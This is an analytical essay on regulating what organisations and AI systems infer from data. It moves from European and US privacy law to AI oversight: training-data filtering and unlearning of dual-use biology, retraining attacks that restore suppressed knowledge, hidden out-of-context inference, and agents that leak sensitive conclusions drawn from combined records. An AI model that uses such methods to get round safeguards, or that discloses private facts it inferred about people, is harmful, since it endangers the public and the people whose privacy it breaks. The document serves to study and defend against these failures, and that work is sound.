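European data protection law gives people more control over the data a company collects than over how the company evaluates them. For this reason, Wachter and Mittelstadt call inferences "economy class" personal data in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They propose a new right covering two kinds of high-risk inference: those that invade privacy or damage someone's reputation, and those that are hard to verify but that companies use for important decisions.

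Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to explain:

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for it;
2. why it is relevant and acceptable for the intended purpose;
3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person could later challenge an inference that she considered unreasonable.

Suppose a bank wants to predict missed loan payments from how often customers browse its website at 3 a.m. Under the proposal, a regulator might reject the prediction at the first step, even if it is fairly accurate, because it would penalise nurses who work nights. So a company could not defend an inference just by showing that it is usually right. But people will disagree about which data are acceptable, and regulators or courts would have to decide.

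The right could also be too broad. If a newspaper analyses company records and concludes that a minister took bribes, its inference damages his reputation and may be hard to verify. Requiring the newspaper to justify its method before it could investigate would benefit the minister more than the public. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that lawmakers would have to balance the right against freedom of expression, trade secrets and the freedom to run a business. The right would probably need an exemption for journalism, like the one in the GDPR.

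### A duty to show that inferences are valid

Mukundan and colleagues would require institutions that rely on an inference for a decision with serious consequences to prepare a "Validity Case", which states the claim, the evidence for it and the uses the evidence supports. If the evidence proved inadequate, the institution might have to narrow the use, withdraw the claim or reconsider earlier decisions.

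They give the example of an employer whose model predicts how long applicants will stay in a job. The employer takes a low score as a sign that an applicant lacks diligence and rejects her. It would have to show three things:

- *Construct validity:* the score measures diligence, although people also leave jobs because of poor conditions or better offers.
- *Internal validity:* the evidence supports the claimed link, and something else, such as a bad manager, does not explain it.
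- *External validity:* the link also holds for these applicants, including kinds of people the employer has never hired.

An accurate prediction can still support a false conclusion about a person. Suppose a university predicts students' marks from their admission test scores but leaves out the quality of their schools. Mukundan and colleagues use a standard formula for the resulting error:

b₁ − β₁ = β₂ × Cov(X₁, X₂) / Var(X₁)

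Here X₁ is the test score and X₂ is school quality. β₁ and β₂ are their weights in a model that uses both, and b₁ is the test score's weight when it is the only input. Cov measures how much scores and school quality vary together, and Var measures how much scores vary. If β₁ is 0.3, β₂ is 0.5 and the fraction is 0.4, then b₁ is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5.

If a student scored 10 points lower than another, the university would predict that her mark will be 5 points lower. If both students came from equally good schools, the expected difference would be only 3 points. The university may be right about her likely mark but wrong to treat the whole 5-point difference as a lack of ability.

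The duty would not rule out useful medical inference. Models can use photographs of the retina to detect a serious eye disease caused by diabetes, and Mukundan and colleagues consider this inference well supported because the disease has visible signs and specialists can check the results. A hospital would still need more evidence before letting such a model choose treatments.

The duty could cause harm if regulators demanded an explanation for every successful prediction. A model might predict which patients will develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, hours before doctors notice, without anyone knowing how it does so. Later tests would show whether it was right, but patients the hospital could have saved might die while it waited for an explanation. Mukundan and colleagues partly answer this objection because they do not require every input to a prediction to be a cause of the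 outcome.

Medical researchers need even more freedom to draw inferences, because they often cannot show that an inference is valid until they have drawn and tested it. A duty on institutions that rely on an inference allows this, but a duty on anyone who draws one, as Wachter and Mittelstadt propose, would need a research exemption.

### Regulating harm instead of kinds of data

Solove would regulate data by harm and risk instead of by category, and gives a new example of why in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (2026). To protect people's thoughts, several American states have classified data about the nervous system as sensitive, but companies can learn a great deal about someone's mental life from other data.

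Under a harm-based law, the same inference could be lawful or unlawful depending on its use. A clinic that infers a pregnancy might use it to protect the patient by warning her about a medicine, while an employer might use it to cancel her promotion. A shop that sends baby coupons to an address she shares with her parents puts her at risk, and it may not know how large the risk is. If the shop does this to a million people and only one in 1,000 suffers serious harm, that is still 1,000 people.

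The difficulty is deciding what counts as harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had compared customers' names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches. The Supreme Court held that the 1,853 people whose false alerts the agency had sent to other businesses could sue for damages, but the 6,332 whose alerts it had kept in its own files could not. On this view, a false and insulting inference does no harm that a federal court can remedy until somebody else sees it.

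Legislators could define harm more broadly and have a regulator enforce the law, because a regulator does not have to show that it was injured. But companies would probably assess their own risks first, and they have an obvious incentive to rate those risks as low.

### When a conclusion leaves no trace

All these proposals are hard to enforce if nobody records the inference. A manager who guesses that an applicant is pregnant can reject her and write "not a good fit". A hiring model may in effect predict pregnancy even though it outputs only a score, and the employer could then prepare a justification for the score without knowing that there was also an inference about pregnancy to justify.

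Laws that restrict a conclusion work better against products built to draw it than against general-purpose models. The AI Act's bans cover selling such products as well as using them, and a company that sells emotion recognition to employers has to advertise it to find customers. An employer that uploads interview videos to a general-purpose model and asks which applicants seem enthusiastic leaves much less evidence.

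Regulators can test compliance with use rules from outside an organization. A regulator could send an employer 500 pairs of applications that are identical except that one in each pair hints at pregnancy. If 150 applications without the hint led to interviews but only 100 with it did, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The regulator would not need to know whether a person or a model had made the inference, or whether anyone had written it down. But the test detects only inferences that affect decisions, so it would not detect an employer that worked out who was pregnant and still treated every applicant alike.

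## What does this mean for overseeing highly capable models?

Much AI oversight also consists of source rules. A developer may filter dangerous texts out of a model's training data, or try to make the model forget them afterwards. A company that uses an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, usually decides which files the agent may open. These controls work well for facts that a model can learn only by reading them, but much less well for facts that it can work out from the information it still has.

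### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without material on dual-use biology. Dual-use biology has medical uses but could also help someone make a biological weapon.

Software listed key terms from 24,453 documents on such topics, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. The strictest filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In the final stage, a less strict version kept flagged documents that a second model classified as harmless.

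Measuring what the models did not know was hard. On the standard multiple-choice test, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which a model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

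The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or word fragments) of the kind of biology text that had been filtered out. Earlier defences had failed within a few hundred steps. This resistance matters most for models that anyone can download and retrain. The retraining took only 17 hours on two processors, so the filter mainly protects against people who lack suitable texts. The dataset and tests that the researchers borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to make.

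The filtered models could still use facts supplied later. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and a filtered model answered them well when it could read the relevant abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model adds little danger if people can look up the same information themselves. That is true when one abstract contains the whole answer, as in this test. A model would add much more danger if it could combine a hundred abstracts that no novice could piece together, but the test did not measure that ability.

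### Making a model forget

Filtering training data requires training a model again from the start, so developers also try to remove knowledge from finished models, a process researchers call unlearning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, warns that unlearning may suppress a behaviour without removing the knowledge behind it.

One of O'Brien's experiments supports this. The team took an unfiltered model and applied circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. At first this worked about as well as filtering. The team then trained the model further on general text unrelated to dangerous biology, and the suppressed knowledge quickly returned. That text could hardly have supplied the knowledge, so it must have been in the model all along.

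Circuit breaking had one advantage, in that it stopped models from answering even when they were given the abstract. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no model withstood an attacker who both retrained it and supplied the abstract.

Suppression may work better during training than after it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and alternated ordinary training with steps that made the model worse at predicting such text. To match an unfiltered model's performance on medical papers, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. The model had only a billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether the method works as well on the largest models.

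Developers can limit what a model knows about a subject and still train it to refuse dangerous questions about it. The risk is that a model that knows nothing about the subject might fail to recognise such questions. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words from the training data instead of whole documents. Their models could still tell when a question belonged to the filtered subject, and developers could train them to refuse it. Models trained without the whole documents did worse at this.

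However well these methods work, they remove statements of a fact and leave the evidence for it, so a model may still be able to infer the fact.

### Hints scattered across the training data

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a model could recover a fact that none of its training documents stated. The researchers gave five famous cities code names such as "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5 to predict the distance and direction between each one and other cities. A typical document said that City 50337 was 16,900 km from Sydney. The researchers added errors to the distances and left out every known city within 2,000 km of the coded city, so that no single document would reveal its identity.

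The hints were enough because a few distances can locate a city. One distance puts the city on a huge circle around Sydney. A second gives another circle that crosses the first at two points, and a third usually settles which point is right. After the model had seen about 5,000 such examples per city, the researchers asked it what City 50337 was. On average, it named the right city 56% of the time. It did this without seeing the examples again or writing out any reasoning, so an overseer who read its answer would not have seen how it got there.

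Another task required models to combine more evidence. The researchers trained models on individual tosses of biased coins, then tested whether they could tell if a coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses. The models' answers were often inaccurate, but the probabilities they gave let the researchers identify the right coin for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight versions of GPT-4.

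These results come from artificial data sets, each teaching one narrow task. The models already knew about Paris and only had to connect it to a code name, which is easier than rediscovering biology that a filter has removed. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences where safety was at stake. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and the leading models of 2026 are far stronger than either.

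*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites evidence that models can infer, from examples alone, what behaviour their developers are training them to display, and that they learn more from sources that other training data show to be reliable. A filter that checks one document at a time cannot detect either kind of learning, because the information lies in how documents relate to each other.

### Agents that combine permitted records

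Agents create a more immediate problem, since they can collect evidence while they work. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employee who asks an assistant to prepare his expense report and lets it use his bank statement, calendar, contacts and search history. The assistant finds a restaurant charge that matches a lunch in his calendar. His contacts list his lunch companion as a recruiter for a competitor, and he has searched online for whether non-compete agreements are valid. In the report, the assistant tells his manager that he may be looking for another job.

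The researchers built 1,000 invented cases of this kind. In each, two to five records together supported the sensitive conclusion, but no single record did. The model chose which of six tools it needed, then received the records from those tools and wrote its answer. Other models judged whether the answer completed the task and whether it stated or clearly implied the sensitive fact.

The six models tested completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and revealed the sensitive fact in 88.6% of them. The disclosure rate rose from 78.7% when the conclusion required two records to 93.4% when it required five. More records probably made the conclusion harder to reach, but they may also have made the models more confident in it.

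Stricter file permissions would not have prevented the inference, because the researchers designed the tasks so that the agent needed every one of the revealing records. Removing unnecessary tools barely changed the result. Checking each record separately does not help either, and checking every combination soon becomes impractical. Four records have 11 combinations of two or more, while 20 records have 1,048,555.

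In this study, the models rarely held back a conclusion simply because the task did not require it. The researchers built cases in which a leak was possible, so these figures do not show how often assistants reveal secrets in ordinary use. A model also checked the other models' answers, although people who reviewed a sample agreed with about 90% of its judgments.

The pieces of a private fact can also be spread across several agents. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, study a system in which each agent has its own harmless data and an outsider reconstructs a private fact by questioning the agents one after another. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of agent privacy, finds that controls on individual steps address this kind of leak least. A bank's information barriers have the same weakness if they check each document but not the answer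 drawn from them.

It may be hard to hold anyone responsible when a series of steps exposes private information. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) describes a person who tells a friend a secret. The friend mentions it at a dinner, and a guest repeats it to the person's employer. Each conversation may be unremarkable, but together they deprive the person of his privacy. Similarly, if every step an AI agent takes is lawful, the agent does not violate a rule that applies to each step separately.

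A company could instead remove clues before the agent reads a text. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, rewrote online posts to remove clues that the writer's message did not need. The rate at which a model correctly guessed eight personal traits fell from 65.0% to 35.3% on one data set and from 60.7% to 41.0% on another. The effect varied widely by trait. On the first data set, correct guesses about where people lived fell from 59% to 10%, but guesses about their income were as accurate as before. Often only a few phrases reveal a person's town, and software can cut them, but signs of income may run through everything the person writes.

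### A loan agent that guesses customers' sex

If inference makes it hard to control what a model knows, overseers can also control what it does with that knowledge. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives an example. A lender uses an agent to read customers' repayment records and write reminders. For accounts at risk, the agent may propose new terms, debt collection or freezing the account. The lender does not record customers' sex, but the agent sees their names and infers whether each customer is a woman while choosing the right tone for a reminder.

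The authors generated an artificial log of 6,000 accounts and deliberately made the agent harsher towards customers it took for women. They then checked whether an audit could find the bias:

1. The auditor reads the agent's written reasoning to find out which sex it assumed for each customer.
2. The auditor sorts customers into ten groups by their risk of not repaying.
3. Within each group, the auditor compares how often the agent proposed harsh action against presumed women and presumed men.

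At equal risk, the agent proposed harsh action against presumed women 6.0 percentage points more often. An auditor could not have made this comparison from the lender's own records, because they contained no information about sex.

The agent guessed wrong for 902 customers, and 314 of them faced harsh action. Most of the 314 probably would have faced it even if the agent had guessed correctly, because about a third of all customers did. The paper therefore counts too many people when it treats all 314 as harmed by the wrong guess. If half of the 902 were men whom the agent took for women, a six-percentage-point increase in harsh action would account for only about 27 extra cases. Those men would still have a grievance, which an audit based only on customers' true sex could miss.

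A human reviewer is unlikely to catch the problem. In the example, one person checks about 300 proposals a day, which leaves about 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. The reviewer sees a proposed freeze and a risk score, and neither mentions sex. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that the lender remains responsible even if the reviewer approves every proposal.

The audit worked partly because the planted bias was simple and the agent had written down its guess. A real model might act on an inferred trait without mentioning it, since models' stated reasons are often incomplete. In that case, the lender could compare the agent's proposals for identical accounts under men's and women's names, as in the paired test for job applications.

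### Conclusions, statements and actions

Darapaneni and colleagues divide an agent's authority into four kinds of permission. Ordinary access control covers only the first. A lender might apply them to its agent like this:

| Permission | The agent may | The agent may not |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Read names and repayment records | Read customers' private messages |
| Inference | Estimate the risk of a missed payment | Estimate a customer's sex |
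| Tools | Use the letter-writing software | Use the software that freezes accounts |
| Action | Send a reminder | Carry out a freeze without approval |

The inference permission is the hardest to enforce, because a model may guess a customer's sex just by reading her name. A realistic rule would forbid the agent to use the guess for one purpose, assessing risk. The lender could replace names with numbers during risk assessment, and the agent could still use the name to address a letter.

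Developers already restrict some inferences by contract. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers from classifying people by their personal traits or biometric data, including by inferring sensitive attributes. Anthropic's 2024 usage policy had a narrower ban on inferring race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data, much like the ban in the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's wording could cover the loan agent, but Anthropic's would not, because a name is not biometric data. Such terms work best when a customer asks for a forbidden inference, but the lender never asked for one and might not know that the agent was making it.

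A developer can also limit what a model says. In one of Qiao's cases, two models received the same records and had to check whether the records referred to the same person. GPT-5.4 only confirmed the match. Qwen3-32B also explained, without being asked, that a code in the records indicated the person's criminal history.

Instructions to reveal only what the task requires had little effect on four of the models when they answered without reasoning first. The best instruction reduced leaks from 89.4% to 86.7%. When the models reasoned first, the best instruction reduced leaks from 81.4% to 69.8%. In a separate test, training one model on examples of discreet answers reduced its leak rate from 78.4% to 64.8%. These rates are all far too high for an assistant with access to medical or personnel files.

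Limits on what an agent does are easier to enforce, because an action has to pass through software that can block it. Darapaneni and colleagues wrote a sample policy for a purchasing agent that allows an action, refuses it or sends it to a person for review. Of 84 combinations of action, value and origin of the instruction, the policy allowed seven, refused 35 and sent 42 for review. Sending so many to reviewers could recreate the problem of the 96-second check. The policy also judges one action at a time, so it can allow a series of actions that together cause harm, just as file permissions can allow access to files that are revealing when combined.

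### What a test should measure

The expense assistant would pass a conventional audit because it opened only permitted files, followed its instructions and completed the task. To find the problem, a tester has to examine what the model can infer from those files.

Drawing on Qiao's cases, a tester could choose a sensitive fact and confirm that no permitted record states it. The model then tries to infer the fact with no records, with each record alone and with all of them. Suppose it is right 10% of the time with no records, at most 15% with any single record and 70% with all of them. The 10% reflects guesswork and what the model learned in training, and most of the other 60 points come from combining the records.

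The tester should measure whether a model infers a sensitive fact separately from whether its answer reveals that fact. When Qiao's team let four models reason before answering, the sensitive fact appeared in the written reasoning but not the answer in 440 of 4,000 cases. A company that reads only the answers would count these cases as successes, even if it stores the reasoning where other employees can see it.

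Other people may also draw conclusions from what an agent does. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) tests what an observer could learn from the requests agents send to outside services. In the study, agents carried out travel, health, shopping and career tasks for 1,000 invented users, and the 67,950 recorded requests revealed a range of personal traits. *InferPriv* (2026) examines a similar question for the ordinary messages assistants write for their users. An assistant that asks a restaurant for a table after sunset during Ramadan has probably revealed its user's religion without mentioning it.

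Companies would have to repeat these tests whenever they change models, because a stronger model may infer more from the same files. The tests also cover only the facts a tester thinks to ask about, so a company cannot use them to prove that its files are safe in general.

### Should rules follow the source, the use or the user?

One response to these problems is to move towards use rules. *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that data governance will increasingly mean managing rights to "sense, infer, and act on knowledge". Use rules suit the loan agent well because the lender can forbid decisions based on an applicant's sex, however the agent learned it, and an outsider can test the decisions.

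Rules on how information may be used are much weaker when a single use could be catastrophic. A bank that unfairly freezes a customer's account can reverse the freeze and compensate the customer. Making a biological weapon is already a crime, but punishing the maker afterwards would not help the victims. Overseers therefore have good reason to restrict who can obtain knowledge that could cause irreversible harm.

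That is the argument for limiting who may run the strongest models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a moderate version, in which a company filters dangerous biology out of its model and gives only trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, a database that supplies the missing information. The company would have to keep the model on its own servers, because anyone who downloaded it could supply the missing texts themselves.

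Limits on access may only delay the spread of these capabilities. O'Brien's team cite estimates that downloadable models trail the best private ones by six to twelve months. A year may be enough to prepare vaccines or fix software, but a permanent limit would have to cover each new generation of downloadable models too. A permanent limit would also concentrate the ability to infer things in a few companies and governments, which could use it against everyone else.

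Restricting the strongest models does little to protect ordinary privacy. The retailer Target predicted pregnancies with the statistical methods of 2012, and models that anyone can download are already among the best at identifying anonymous people. Restrictions make more sense for conclusions that only the strongest models can reach.

The remaining option is to keep source rules and track provenance better. The survey of agent privacy favours information-flow control, in which software labels each record with the people who may see it and carries the label over to anything an agent derives from it. This applies the rule in *Silverthorne* to an agent's files. In the expense example, the label on the employee's search history would stop a report based on it from reaching his manager.

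The method can label too much as private. If the assistant reads the search history at the start of the day, software set to label cautiously might mark everything the assistant writes afterwards as private, including the restaurant bill. The company would then have to block useful work or let someone remove the labels. The method also would not flag a conclusion drawn entirely from public material.

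### Where source rules still work

Source rules still work well against theft and intrusion. An agent that breaks into a payroll database has done something wrong even if it could have estimated the salaries from job adverts. The owner has lost control of its system, and the agent may have damaged or copied other files. The rule is also fairly easy to apply, because overseers can check access logs to see what the agent opened, without reconstructing its reasoning.

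They also protect facts that nothing else predicts. In the study of agents' requests, the observer recovered only 35 of 16,000 highly specific identifiers, or about 0.2%, although other traits were much easier to infer. A person's shopping may suggest her religion, but a model that has not seen her randomly chosen password can only guess it. The same is true of many laboratory measurements that theory cannot predict.

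Restricting a source can make an inference less certain without preventing it. An assistant that cannot read the employee's search history can still infer from his lunch with a recruiter that he is looking for a job, but the recruiter might be a friend.
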